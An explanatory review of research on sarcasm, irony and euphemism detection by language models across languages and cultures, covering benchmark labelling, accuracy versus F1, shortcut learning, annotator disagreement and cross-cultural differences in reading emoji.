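Multiple-choice test items usually include a scene that lets the reader work out what the speaker means, but posts on Reddit or Twitter often don't. Their writers assumed that readers knew the news, the running joke or the writer's opinions, and a program that sorts posts may be given only the text. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 (2023) roughly matched people at judging sentiment, strength of emotion and political stance, but not at detecting sarcasm.

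Research on sarcastic posts began mostly in English. *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (Joshi et al., 2016) listed just one study each for Chinese, Italian, Czech, Dutch, Greek, Indonesian and Hindi. More languages now have a sarcasm corpus, a collection of texts each labeled, usually as "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic".

### Who decides that a post is sarcastic

The easiest way to label posts is by hashtag. A program collects tweets tagged #sarcasm, deletes the tag and labels them sarcastic, then fills the other class with tweets that never had the tag. This yields thousands of examples without any annotators, but both classes contain errors. Many people are sarcastic without using a hashtag, so their tweets are labelled sincere. Others add the tag because readers would otherwise take them literally. Without its tag, "Great service from my bank today #sarcasm" reads as an ordinary compliment but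 is still labelled sarcastic.

*iSarcasm* (2019) asked people to label their own posts, so its labels capture what the writer intended, which no outsider can be sure of. Existing programs did poorly on these posts, and *iSarcasm* concluded that detecting sarcasm might be harder than earlier research had suggested. But some of the posts may be impossible for a person or a model to classify from the text, because a writer can intend sarcasm and fail to convey it. *iSarcasmEval* (2022) covers intended sarcasm in English and Arabic.

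The other common method is to ask readers. Their labels show how a post comes across, which matters more than intention for finding posts that will offend people. But readers may lack the context that the writer's followers had, and they differ in how much evidence they need to call a post sarcastic, as the three Yoruba annotators of *Yor-Sarc* did. A rating scale doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to choose a cut-off. In the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, an English collection, readers rate replies from 1 to 6. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) counts a rating of 4 or more as sarcastic, but a cut-off of 5 would label some of the same replies sincere.

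### Accuracy and F1

Sarcasm is usually rare, which makes accuracy a poor measure. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are sarcastic. The table compares three programs.

| Program | Sarcastic posts found | Sincere posts wrongly flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not sarcastic" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Always answers "sarcastic" | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.18 |
| Imperfect detector | 70 | 130 | 84% | 0.47 |

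The first program has the best accuracy but is useless. F1 avoids this problem by combining precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are sarcastic, which for the imperfect detector is 70 out of 200, or 35%. Recall is the share of sarcastic posts that the program flags, here 70%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

*SarcasmBench* (2024) tested models on iSarcasmEval's English posts, and its results show that high accuracy can hide a failure to detect sarcasm. Llama 3 8B (2024) classified 84.6% of the posts correctly, compared with 76.1% for the version of ChatGPT tested. But Llama found only 8% of the sarcastic posts, for an F1 of 11.5 out of 100, while ChatGPT found 85%, for an F1 of 49.2. Judging by these figures, about 13% of the posts were sarcastic, so a program that never flagged anything would have been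 about 87% accurate, higher than either model. Qwen 1.5 7B (2024) found 84% of the sarcastic posts but flagged so many sincere ones that its accuracy was 31.4%.

F1 has its own weakness, because it depends on how common sarcasm is in the corpus. A program that always answers "sarcastic" scores 18 out of 100 when a tenth of the posts are sarcastic, 40 when a quarter are and 67 when half are. ChatGPT scored 75.1 on a set of forum posts in which about half were sarcastic, so its 49.2 on iSarcasmEval doesn't necessarily mean those posts were much harder to understand.

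Some researchers use macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the sarcastic and sincere classes. If the classes are the same size, a program that always gives the same answer has a macro F1 of about 0.33.

### Hindi-English headlines

In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) compared four general models with DistilBERT (2019), a much smaller model that they trained to detect sarcasm. The test set had 2,344 items in code-mixed Hindi and English, half of them sarcastic, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the general models on these items and on English ones, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

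| Model | English, no examples | Hindi-English, no examples | English, with examples | Hindi-English, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 (2024) | 69.5 | 60.4 | 65.4 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 66.8 | 49.5 | 69.1 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 65.5 | 58.1 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| Mistral (2023) | 60.8 | 53.4 | 53.3 | 50.3 |

Without examples, every model scored 7 to 17 points higher on English. Llama 3.1 scored 49.5% with an F1 of 0.34, so it was probably giving the same answer to nearly every item. A few examples raised its score by 13 points, so its failure may have been due more to the prompt than to Hindi. With examples, Gemma 3 got worse, and it scored higher on the mixed text than on English.

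DistilBERT reached 83.9%, more than 20 points above the best general model. Majumder and Sen conclude that a small specialised model can outperform much larger general ones when code-mixed data is scarce. But the test items were English news headlines that Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) had translated into a mixture of Hindi and English, not posts that people had written that way. Two annotators checked a sample of the translations and judged 15% unsatisfactory.

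The labels are a bigger problem because every sarcastic headline came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, and every sincere one from *HuffPost*. One headline labeled sarcastic, about a child who misses dead parents on the first day at a refugee camp, is bleak satire that many readers wouldn't call sarcastic. The general models had only the prompt and, at most, a few examples to indicate what "sarcastic" meant. DistilBERT was trained on about 21,000 headlines from the same two publishers, so it could learn *The Onion*'s style. Its 84% score is therefore weak evidence that it would detect sarcasm in a family group chat.

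After training on English headlines alone, DistilBERT scored 56.9% on the mixed Hindi-English text. Adding 2,342 more English headlines raised its score to 64.5%, while adding the same number of mixed headlines instead raised it to 83.9%. Mixed training data clearly helped, but this version of DistilBERT had originally learned from English, so some of the gain may have come simply from learning to read the Hindi words. Those words were also written in Hindi's own script, whereas people often type Hindi in Latin letters.

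A fairer contest would give the general models the same training headlines, and Majumder and Sen plan to do this.

### Indonesian, Slovene, Arabic and Chinese

*IdSarcasm* (Suhartono, Wongso and Tri Handoyo, 2024) tested how well models detect sarcasm in Indonesian Reddit comments and tweets. The best was XLM-R Large (2019), a multilingual model, which had an F1 of 0.63 on Reddit and 0.77 on Twitter after being trained on the task. The nine general models, versions of BLOOMZ and mT0 from 2022, scored between 0.38 and 0.40 on both without that training.

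Those low scores probably don't measure understanding of Indonesian. The four sizes of mT0 all scored between 0.399 and 0.400 on Reddit, although the largest has many times more parameters than the smallest. A program that always answered "sarcastic" would score 0.40 if a quarter of the comments were sarcastic, so these models were probably giving that answer every time. BLOOMZ and mT0 are also far weaker than current models, so their results shouldn't count as evidence of how well a 2026 chatbot handles Indonesian sarcasm.

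*Sarcasm Detection in a Less-Resourced Language* (2024) tests models on Slovene text translated from English. Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was right 68.6% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o (2024). Some models labelled too many sincere texts as sarcastic, so their F1 was fairly high but their accuracy was low. The Llama models also did not always answer with the required 0 or 1. Of the four small models tested, the smallest, SloBERTa, did best, probably because it was made for Slovene while the other three were multilingual.

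Results for recent general models on real posts in Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Spanish are hard to find. Arabic at least has datasets, including iSarcasmEval and ArSarcasm-v2 (2021), which labels each tweet for sarcasm, sentiment and dialect. Chinese has an irony corpus, Ciron, but the best recent evidence for Chinese comes from the multiple-choice questions that Hong and colleagues built from online comments.

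### British, Australian and Indian English

Differences between countries can matter even within one language. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Reddit comments from forums about Australia, Britain and India and had one annotator per country label them. They also collected Google reviews of local businesses, but almost none were sarcastic. They trained nine models on each country's Reddit comments and tested them on other comments from the same forums.

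The table shows the average result. The sarcastic post counts and the bottom row follow from the published dataset sizes and percentages.

| | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are sarcastic | 42% | 22% | 13% |
| Sarcastic posts for training | about 740 | about 220 | about 220 |
| Sarcastic posts in the test | about 210 | about 60 | about 60 |
| Average macro F1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
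| Macro F1 for always answering "not sarcastic" | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Srirag and colleagues conclude that models handle Indian English worst, particularly its sarcasm. Indian English did score lowest on sarcasm, but the models had more than three times as many sarcastic Australian posts to learn from, which could explain the Australian lead. The British and Indian sets had about the same number of sarcastic training posts, and their scores differ by only 0.02, based on about 60 sarcastic test posts each. The evidence for a weakness in Indian English is stronger for sentiment. The models averaged 0.69 at telling positive Reddit comments from negative ones in Indian English, compared with 0.78 in both British and Australian English.

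All nine models date from 2024 or earlier. Mistral Small (2024) and the far smaller multilingual BERT (2018) tied for the highest average score on sarcasm, 0.68. Gemma 2 27B (2024) had the lowest, 0.45, which is close to what a program would score by never answering "sarcastic".

Training Mistral Small on one country's sarcasm improved its score for that country and lowered it for the others. Srirag and colleagues take this as a sign that sarcasm depends on local language and culture. But the forums also covered different subjects. The Indian ones included a Bollywood gossip forum, and the Australian ones included forums about Melbourne and national politics. The lower scores may partly reflect this difference, since a model trained on Australian political sarcasm might also do badly on Australian celebrity gossip.

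The team examined some of the posts that Mistral Small misclassified for sentiment or sarcasm. They counted 97 dialect features and 33 local expressions in 90 Indian posts, and 9 dialect features and 28 local expressions in 70 Australian posts. The misread Indian posts were full of dialect, but these counts don't show that dialect caused the errors, because there is no count for the posts that the model classified correctly.

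The labels are also uncertain. A second annotator relabelled 50 texts per country, and the team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.63 for British sarcasm, 0.51 for Indian and 0.47 for Australian. Sarcasm is so rare in the Indian data that 50 texts would contain only about six sarcastic ones or fewer, so the Indian figure in particular could easily have been different.

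### Shortcuts and length

A model can do well on a corpus by learning some accidental difference between the two classes, which researchers call shortcut learning. The usual test doesn't detect this because it uses a held-out part of the same corpus, which contains the same accidental difference. In *When Benchmarks Mislead* (July 2026), Haroon trained the small multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa (2019) on one corpus and tested it on another corpus for the same task.

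The most striking result involves fake news in Urdu rather than sarcasm. In the first corpus, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. In the second, both kinds averaged about 160 to 170 words, and the model labeled 99.7% of them fake. Haroon concludes that it had learned to treat long articles as fake, which is plausible. As a check, Haroon cut every article in the first corpus to 50 words, and the model's score barely fell, from 0.929 to 0.922. This doesn't settle the question, because the real articles already averaged 35 words and were probably still shorter than the fake ones after the cut.

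Haroon's English news results are more relevant to the Hindi-English study. All the real articles in the ISOT corpus came from the news agency Reuters. XLM-RoBERTa and simple programs that only count words and word pairs both classified ISOT perfectly. When tested on articles from a wider range of sources, the ISOT-trained model was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing. It had apparently learned to recognise Reuters. DistilBERT may likewise have learned to recognise *The Onion*, in which case its 84% could fall just as sharply on sarcasm from other sources.

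Haroon's sarcasm experiments are only in English, and the results are less alarming than the paper suggests. A model trained on forum posts scored 0.788 on forum posts and 0.642 on tweets, which Haroon describes as a drop of nearly 15 points. But tweets seem to be harder, because even a model trained on tweets scored only 0.688 on them. Training on forum posts instead of tweets therefore lowered the score on tweets by about five points.

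In the other direction, from tweets to forum posts, Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.004 and attributes it to the difference in length. This score is unreliable, because the paper also states that a technical error prevented the experiment from finishing, and even a model that gave every forum post the same label would have scored about 0.33. Length is also an unlikely explanation. Ironic and sincere tweets in the training corpus both averaged about 14 words, so the model had no basis for associating length with irony.

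The word-counting programs are a better guide to which sarcasm scores to distrust. On tweets they scored 0.66 and XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.688, so a program can get most of that score from vocabulary alone. The same is true of the Indonesian tweets in *IdSarcasm*, where word counting scored 0.71 and the best model 0.77. On the Indonesian Reddit comments, the scores were 0.49 and 0.63. This wider gap makes the Reddit result better evidence that the model learned something besides telltale words, even though its score was lower than on Twitter.

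Artificial data can produce even more misleading scores. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026) report in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* that models were almost perfect on sarcasm written by language models but no better than chance on sarcasm written by people. They attribute this to generated text being more predictable than human writing, which gives a model a pattern to match. This shortcut probably didn't affect the Hindi-English study, because Gemini translated both the sincere and the sarcastic headlines. The risk is greater when researchers add generated sarcastic examples to a small corpus in a language with little data.

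### Euphemisms in seven languages

One of these shortcuts is harder to use in corpora of euphemisms, which are softer or indirect terms for sensitive subjects. Researchers start with a list of phrases and collect texts in which each phrase may or may not be a euphemism. In *The Multilingual Euphemism Benchmark*, for example, "pull the plug" is a euphemism when it means ending a patient's life support, but not when it means cancelling a project or unplugging a device. Because the phrase appears in both classes, a program can't classify a text just by spotting it. Sarcasm has no comparable list, because almost any sentence can be sarcastic in the right situation.

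The benchmark puts the data for all seven languages in one format and gives baseline scores for a small model, GPT-5-nano (2025), averaged over five runs. This makes it easier to compare models later. Comparisons between languages are less dependable because each language has its own phrases and texts, and the labels may not be equally reliable. *FEED PETs* (2023), an earlier multilingual collection, had native speakers and language experts choose the phrases and label the texts, but there were too few annotators to measure agreement in each language. Its creators assumed that agreement would be similar to that for American English.

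*When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that a euphemism that exists in both Turkish and English may still be hard for a model to carry over from one to the other. It also cites a 2025 study in which models learned euphemisms better in languages with little data when they were trained on one language after another instead of all at once, but some models, including XLM-R, then lost part of what they had learned earlier.

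### Readers who disagree

MultiPICo (2024) keeps every reader's label, whereas most corpora keep only the majority vote and don't show how close it was. It contains 18,778 replies from Reddit and Twitter in Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Readers saw the original post and decided whether the reply was ironic. The 506 readers gave 94,342 labels, and the corpus records details such as each reader's age, gender and nationality.

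Readers disagree about irony often enough to affect any score. An average of almost five readers labelled each text in *EPIC*, an English corpus from 2023, and *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports that they disagreed on 66% of the texts. By majority vote, about a quarter of the corpus is ironic. When the vote is three to two, a model that picks the minority label gets no credit, although two of the five readers chose the same label.

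*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition for researchers that used MultiPICo. Programs had to predict how readers' opinions would divide or what individual readers would answer, rather than a single correct label. A program that predicts that 60% of readers will find a reply ironic is therefore right if 60% of them do.

*EPIC* also helps in studying national differences because it contains five regional varieties of English, judged by readers from the five corresponding countries. It compares judgments by origin, age and gender, and builds models to reflect the views of particular groups. But nationality is only one source of disagreement, and two Irish readers may differ more over a particular joke than the average Irish reader and the average Indian reader do.

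### Chinese, American and British readers

In a study by Du and colleagues, Chinese participants rated sarcastic comments as slightly less sarcastic on average than Americans did. In one item, Aimee notices that Abi's drawing isn't very good and texts her, "Great drawing." Participants rated from 1 to 8 how likely Abi was to think that Aimee disliked the drawing, and a higher score meant that they took the comment as more sarcastic. For sarcastic criticism like this, Chinese participants averaged 4.59 and Americans 4.81. For sarcastic praise, the averages were 4.66 and 4.93.

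The differences are statistically significant but amount to about a quarter of a point on an eight-point scale. Two readers from the same country could easily differ by more. Reading in a second language could explain a gap this size.

Du and colleagues also measured each participant's cultural values. People with more collectivist values understood sarcasm better, while people who were less comfortable with uncertainty understood it worse. On average, the Chinese group was both more collectivist and less comfortable with uncertainty than the American group, and it did slightly worse on the task. A model that relied on the stereotype of indirect, collectivist cultures would wrongly predict that the Chinese participants would do better.

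National differences are clearer in how people react to sarcasm once they notice it. In *The role of social status in sarcasm interpretation*, Zhu and Filik (2024) had people in Britain and China rate comments from speakers whose status was higher than, equal to or lower than the recipient's. As in their earlier study, British participants found sarcasm more polite than literal criticism, while Chinese participants found it more aggressive. When the speaker had higher status, British participants found the sarcasm less amusing and slightly more aggressive, while Chinese participants found it less aggressive and more polite.

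In the earlier study, Zhu and Filik (2023) also found that British participants who used more sarcasm themselves saw less sarcasm and aggression in other people's comments, while Chinese participants who used more sarcasm saw more of both. In both countries, people who were better at working out what others think perceived more sarcasm.

### What counts as a correct answer

These differences make it hard to say what a model should answer. Suppose 70% of British readers and 40% of Indian readers find an English reply ironic. The gold label will probably be "ironic" if all the annotators are British and "not ironic" if they are all Indian. A model that gives the same answer in both cases will then be marked wrong under one of the labels. That error shows which readers the model resembles, but not that it misunderstood the words.

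Whether writers or readers should label a post depends on how the label will be used. A company measuring customer satisfaction needs to know what each writer meant, so labels from the writers are best. A moderator who wants to know whether a joke will cause offence needs the judgment of the people who will read it. When the writer and reader come from different countries, both the intended meaning and the reader's interpretation matter. If a British manager's joke hurts a Chinese employee, an assistant that explains only what the manager meant may not explain why it hurt.

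A model's answer can be wrong even when readers disagree about a post. If writers labeled their own posts, the correct answer is what the writer meant, although that may be impossible to recover from the text. If readers provided the labels, a reply that nine out of ten find ironic can be treated as ironic, and a model that calls it sincere is wrong. A single label is misleading mainly when readers are closely divided.

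Testing a model against one country's readers requires many of those readers to label each reply. MultiPICo averages only five labels per reply, and in languages with readers from several countries, each country may supply just one or two. That is too few to show how Mexicans, for example, would split over a particular Spanish reply. Researchers can still compare national averages over thousands of replies, but a model could match a country's average exactly and still be wrong about which replies its readers find ironic.

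## How people in different cultures read and use emoji

An emoji can show whether a short message is sincere or ironic, but often only to readers who know how the sender's community uses it. The people who supply the gold labels for a test interpret emoji differently depending on their country, age and the app they use. Some of this variation comes from the pictures, because the Unicode standard gives each emoji a code and a name, but Apple, Android and Windows each draw it differently. The Chinese app WeChat also has its own set.

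### Naming the emotion on a face

In *Individual differences in emoji comprehension*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 253 Chinese and 270 English adults to label 24 emoji faces, which showed six emotions in the Apple, Android, Windows and WeChat designs. Participants chose from six words, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. The table gives the percentage who chose the intended emotion, with the results for Apple, Android and Windows averaged.

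| Emotion | English, other platforms | Chinese, other platforms | English, WeChat | Chinese, WeChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 98 | 93 | 96 | 94 |
| Surprised | 97 | 79 | 79 | 84 |
| Angry | 95 | 71 | 74 | 82 |
| Sad | 98 | 60 | 91 | 57 |
| Fearful | 53 | 46 | 54 | 30 |
| Disgusted | 44 | 38 | 50 | 63 |

The 30% for fear is probably a misprint. It implies an average gap of about 12 points between the groups, but the paper's statistical model estimates a gap of four or five.

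The English participants scored higher overall on every emotion except disgust, where the difference was not significant. On WeChat's emoji, though, the Chinese participants did better on surprise, anger and disgust. Chen and colleagues conclude that platform does not explain the effect of culture, but they tested whether culture affected scores through platform, and that test was very unlikely to find an effect because every participant saw all four platforms. A better test would check whether the gap between the groups varies by platform, as it appears to in the table.

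The gap was by far the largest for sad faces, at about 37 points, and it was wide on every platform. The English participants were more familiar with these faces, but familiarity accounted for only about three of those points. The published results don't show which words the Chinese participants chose instead.

It may be wrong to call these scores "accuracy", because the researchers decided in advance which emotion each face represented. Chen and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants may have scored lower because they use these emoji differently. If four in ten Chinese readers see something other than sadness in a face, a test of Chinese messages should not treat "sad" as the only right answer.

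The study may also understate the cultural difference. It sorted people by ethnicity and recruited partly through Facebook groups. China blocks Facebook, so some of the Chinese participants may have lived abroad.

Scores also fell with age, by roughly three to six points per decade on surprise, fear, sadness and anger. Women scored two to five points higher than men on happiness, fear, sadness and anger. These differences are much smaller than the cultural gap on sad faces, but the effect of a forty-year age difference could be as large as the cultural gap on anger.

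### The unfriendly smile

Chinese participants almost always labelled the happy faces "happy", but "sarcastic" was not among the choices. On WeChat, a smiling face can signal displeasure. *Respecting the Old and Loving the Young* (Cui, 2022) reports that older Chinese users send it as a sincere smile, while many younger ones use it to express sarcasm or to show that they are lost for words. *Your Smiling Face is Impolite to Me* (Yang and Qian) found that adding the emoji made a WeChat message less polite and did not soften one that was already rude.

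Cui tested how much people's interpretation of a smiling-face emoji depends on who sends it. In one scene, Xiao Li takes Lao Zhang camping, and Lao Zhang comments, "You chose a good place", with a smiling face. (*Xiao* before a surname suggests a young person and *Lao* an old one.) Participants decided whether the sender really liked the place and rated the comment's friendliness from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings from 175 native Mandarin speakers.

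| Sender | Readers aged 18–30 | Readers aged 40–58 |
|---|---|---|
| Young, close to the recipient | 3.59 | 5.67 |
| Young, distant | 3.38 | 5.44 |
| Old, close | 4.95 | 5.69 |
| Old, distant | 4.17 | 5.65 |

Older readers found the comments friendly whoever sent them. Younger readers were warier, especially of young senders. When the two people in the scene were close, the odds that a younger reader would see sarcasm were about seven times as high for a young sender as for an old one. For example, if younger readers took 20% of an old sender's comments as sarcastic, they would take about 63% of a young sender's comments that way. When the two people were not close, the odds were only about twice as high for a young sender.

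In a second experiment, 344 new participants judged the sender's age themselves. Among younger readers, the odds of seeing sarcasm were now 38 times as high for senders they judged to be young in close relationships, and 14 times as high in distant ones. These ratios are hard to interpret, because a reader who sensed sarcasm may have concluded that the sender was young. The questions also drew attention to the emoji, which the first experiment had tried to disguise. Older readers again paid little attention to the sender's age, but this time they saw sarcasm more often when the two people were not close.

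Every ambiguous comment in Cui's experiments included the smiling emoji, so the experiments can't show how much the emoji affected people's interpretations. *Is That a Genuine Smile?* (2024) compared statements with and without it. When the context already made a statement sarcastic, the emoji made it seem more sarcastic to teenagers and people in their twenties.

Only some Chinese readers therefore share this convention. A 25-year-old in Xiamen may take offence at a smile emoji that her mother would send with affection, though she is less likely to if she knows her mother sent it.

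### Winks, smiles and irony

People in Western countries more often mark irony with a wink (😉). The University of Illinois News Bureau reports that readers in a 2018 study of brain responses took ironic emoji into account almost immediately and processed them much like ironic words.

In *The impact of emojis on verbal irony comprehension in computer-mediated communication* (2024), Yiran Du had 48 Chinese and 48 American participants read scenes containing irony, with a wink, a smile or no emoji. The wink helped the Americans understand the irony, and the smile helped the Chinese participants. The groups differed even though the Chinese participants apparently came from an English-medium setting and may have known Western habits better than most Chinese people do.

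*Was this person being ironic?* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in China and the UK. Participants found irony harder to understand than literal statements, but they remembered it better in a memory test. Emoji that suited each culture improved both understanding and memory. Du and colleagues suggest that such emoji make readers process the message more deeply.

Xue and Lee (2025), in *How emojis and relationships shape sarcasm perception in computer-mediated communication*, asked 127 Chinese participants to rate ambiguous replies in 36 scenes. The scenes varied in the emoji, the relationship between the two people, and whether the words were positive or negative. The unamused face (😒) effectively signalled sarcastic criticism. A wink tended to make a positive reply seem less sarcastic. The smile, the smirk and the face with tears of joy did little to resolve the ambiguity.

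The results for the wink are consistent. In Du's experiment, the wink helped Americans, while the smile helped Chinese readers. Xue and Lee suggest that Chinese readers may take a wink as a sign of goodwill. *The Effect of Emojis on L2 Irony Processing for Chinese EFL Learners*, by Su and Habil (2026), supports this: more than 80% of the 20 Chinese students who rated the wink called it slightly positive. An American who adds a wink emoji to a sarcastic compliment could therefore make a Chinese reader more likely to take the compliment as sincere.

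The results for the smile are harder to reconcile, since it helped Chinese readers in both of Du's studies but did little in Xue and Lee's. The tasks may explain the difference, because Du measured whether people understood an ironic remark, while Xue and Lee measured how sarcastic an ambiguous reply seemed. A smile can be sincere or sarcastic, so it may strengthen a suspicion of sarcasm that the scene has already raised but not be enough to create one. *Is That a Genuine Smile?*, where the smile strengthened sarcasm that was already clear, fits this explanation. Age could also matter, because a sample with more people over 40 would probably show a weaker effect. Giving the same Chinese readers both clear and ambiguous scenes could settle the question.

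Su and Habil's experiments show that an emoji can also help readers understand irony without marking the message as ironic. Chinese students read English messages such as "Right on time again Heather", sent to someone who was late, with or without an angry face (😠). They understood this kind of sarcastic criticism better with the angry face. It shows how the sender feels, so the reader only has to notice that the words don't match. For ironic praise, the paper's abstract reports that adding an emoji didn't improve accuracy, but its results section reports a significant gain. This analysis used only 25 students' answers.

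### The case for shared meaning

Emoji look more universal in large collections of posts than in these experiments. In *Sentiment of Emojis* (Kralj Novak, Smailović and colleagues, 2015), 83 annotators labelled 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as positive, neutral or negative. About 70,000 of the tweets contained emoji. Each emoji's sentiment score is the share of its uses in positive tweets minus the share in negative ones. The red heart scored 0.75, with 79% of its uses in positive tweets and 4% in negative ones. The team compared each language's scores with the combined scores for all the languages and found no evidence of significant differences.

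This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The correlation with the combined scores was 0.83 for English, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.55 for Spanish and 0.41 for Portuguese. Spanish supplied almost a third of the tweets with emoji, so its scores strongly influenced the combined ones and should have matched them well. For Albanian, the correlation was not significant, but the comparison covered only 19 emoji. Even when a correlation is significant, the two sets of scores can still differ. Kralj Novak and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours languages with more tweets, and suggest comparing each language with a ranking that excludes it.

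The annotators agreed more often on tweets with emoji (64% of the time) than on tweets without them (58%). This fits the idea that emoji make a writer's attitude clearer, although the two sets of tweets may have differed in other ways.

In *How cosmopolitan are emojis?*, Barbieri, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) compared the meaning of emoji instead of their sentiment. They represented each emoji by the words that tend to appear near it, so emoji used in similar posts count as similar in meaning. According to *Unlocking Cross-Lingual Sentiment Analysis through Emoji* (2024), they found that the 150 most popular emoji kept their meanings across American English, British English, Spanish and Italian.

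A larger study of tweets from 30 countries also found many similarities in emoji use. *How does the world use emojis?* (2021) quotes the study's lead author, the engineer Mayank Kejriwal, as saying that about 100 emoji are used most often and that universal emotions dominate. Chen and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the use and interpretation of emoji vary by country. Both can be true, since countries can favour the same emoji and still differ in how they use and interpret them.

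### Comparing East and West

The studies by Kralj Novak and Barbieri covered only European languages. *Studying Cultural Differences in Emoji Usage across the East and the West* (Guntuku, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared posts from 2014 in the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and China. East and West favoured many of the same emoji, with a correlation of 0.745 between their rankings by frequency. To compare meaning, the team measured how similar the emoji were to each other within each country, then correlated those similarities between countries. The correlation was 0.59 between East and West, compared with 0.65 to 0.79 among the Western countries.

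The emoji linked to words for anger and happiness were the most alike across cultures, while those for sadness, fear, surprise and disgust were less alike. The result for sadness fits Chen and colleagues' finding on sad faces, but they also found a sizeable gap on anger.

Some of the difference between East and West may have little to do with meaning. The Chinese posts came from Weibo and the others from Twitter, so differences between the two sites could look like cultural ones. The method also counts a difference in subject matter as a difference in meaning. Rice and ramen emoji were closest to words about eating in the East, and meat emoji were closest in the West, but this could be because people in the two regions write about different foods, even if they understand the emoji the same way.

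*Semantics and Sentiment* (2024), by Zhou, de Souza and colleagues, asked thirty speakers each of English, European Portuguese and Mandarin to define ten common emoji in one word (summarised in Deep Paper's *Lost in Translation?*). The most frequent definitions were very similar in all three languages, such as "fire" for the fire emoji and "crying" for the loudly crying face (😭). Participants then read real tweets and judged whether each emoji kept its literal meaning. The loudly crying face often didn't, because people also used it in positive tweets to mean crying with laughter.

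English and Chinese speakers differed significantly in how often they judged an emoji figurative. However, the specific emoji predicted their judgments much better than their language did. According to the summary, English and Portuguese speakers were closer to each other than to Chinese speakers, but Chinese and Portuguese speakers did not differ significantly. The results therefore don't show a clear split between East and West.

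*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026), the most recent comparison, covers more than 100 million posts about shares and cryptocurrencies, including tweets in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish. The table compares emoji in English tweets with the same emoji in the other languages. A reversal means that an emoji was mostly positive in English and mostly negative in the other language, or the other way round. Reversals of common emoji count for more. A closest match means that the emoji used most similarly in the other language was the same emoji.

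| English compared with | Correlation of sentiment | Reversals | Closest match is the same emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.73 | 7.1% | 4% |
| Turkish | 0.79 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Japanese | 0.85 | 3.5% | 9% |

Emoji rarely changed from positive to negative between languages, but their finer meanings matched poorly. Japanese had the highest agreement with English on sentiment, so cultural distance doesn't predict agreement here.

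There are two reasons for caution about the high agreement on sentiment. First, investors share a subject and much of their slang, so the finding may well not apply to general social media. Mahrous and Di Pietro warn that results from general social media may not carry over to specialised communities either. Second, GPT-5 (2025) labelled the sentiment of the tweets in all four languages. People checked 2,700 of its labels, but if it tended to read emoji the English way in every language, the languages would look more alike than they are.

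### Does sentiment transfer while irony does not?

A reasonable first guess is that people across cultures agree more on the sentiment of emoji than on which ones signal irony. Studies of sentiment mostly find agreement across languages, while the experiments on irony find that Chinese and Western readers rely on different face emoji. But none of these studies measured both with the same emoji and the same people. The sentiment studies also contain little evidence about irony, and Mahrous and Di Pietro say they did not study sarcasm or humour.

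An average can also hide an ironic use. Suppose people in one country use a smile sincerely in 95 of 100 messages and to show displeasure in five, while in another country the split is 80 to 20. The average sentiment scores would be 0.9 and 0.6. Both are positive, so a count of reversals would show no difference, although the smile signals displeasure four times as often in the second country. Methods based on nearby words can also miss irony, because a sarcastic smile after "You chose a good place" appears next to the same words as a sincere one.

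An emoji's sentiment doesn't always carry over between cultures, either. O'Boyle and Doyle (2023), in *Not Just Iconic*, asked 57 mainly American participants, some of whom used WeChat, to rate 105 WeChat emoji. For eight of them, participants who knew the emoji well gave significantly different positivity ratings from those who knew it less well. One of the eight is a raised fist, which WeChat users read as encouragement, probably because of the Chinese cheer *jiāyóu* (literally "add oil"), while non-users saw a threat. Another shows the number 666, which means "awesome" in Chinese internet slang but suggests the devil to many Westerners.

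Knowledge of Chinese culture did not fully explain these differences, since it was related to the ratings for only four of the eight emoji. One of the other four was a man in a green shirt, which users understood as a hug and non-users could not interpret, however well they knew Chinese culture. People apparently learn some meanings by using the app. The study had only 57 participants and used a strict statistical test, so it could easily have missed smaller differences, and eight is probably an underestimate.

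People in several countries share some ironic or playful uses of emoji, such as the loudly crying face for laughter. In the European tweets that Kralj Novak and colleagues studied, 34% of this emoji's uses were in positive tweets and 44% in negative ones.

An angry face after a compliment shows the sender's real feeling, so anyone who recognises anger has a good chance of noticing the irony. A wink or a smile doesn't show displeasure, so the reader has to have learned that people use it to signal irony. If so, the unamused face should work as a sign of sarcasm in more countries than the wink or the smile. This is still a guess, because Xue and Lee tested the unamused face only on Chinese readers.

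### Horses, pills and sharks

Some emoji have meanings that depend on the sound of a word. Sixth Tone's *How Emojis Have Become a Language Within a Language in China* (2026) describes how the horse face can stand for words that sound like *mǎ*, the Chinese word for horse, including "mother", "mosaic" and "marked". Chinese users post a horse face under a useful post to show interest in it. In 2026, the Year of the Horse, they also send the emoji with New Year greetings. But someone who writes that they are "stepping on" a horse face is swearing, because the emoji replaces a profanity.

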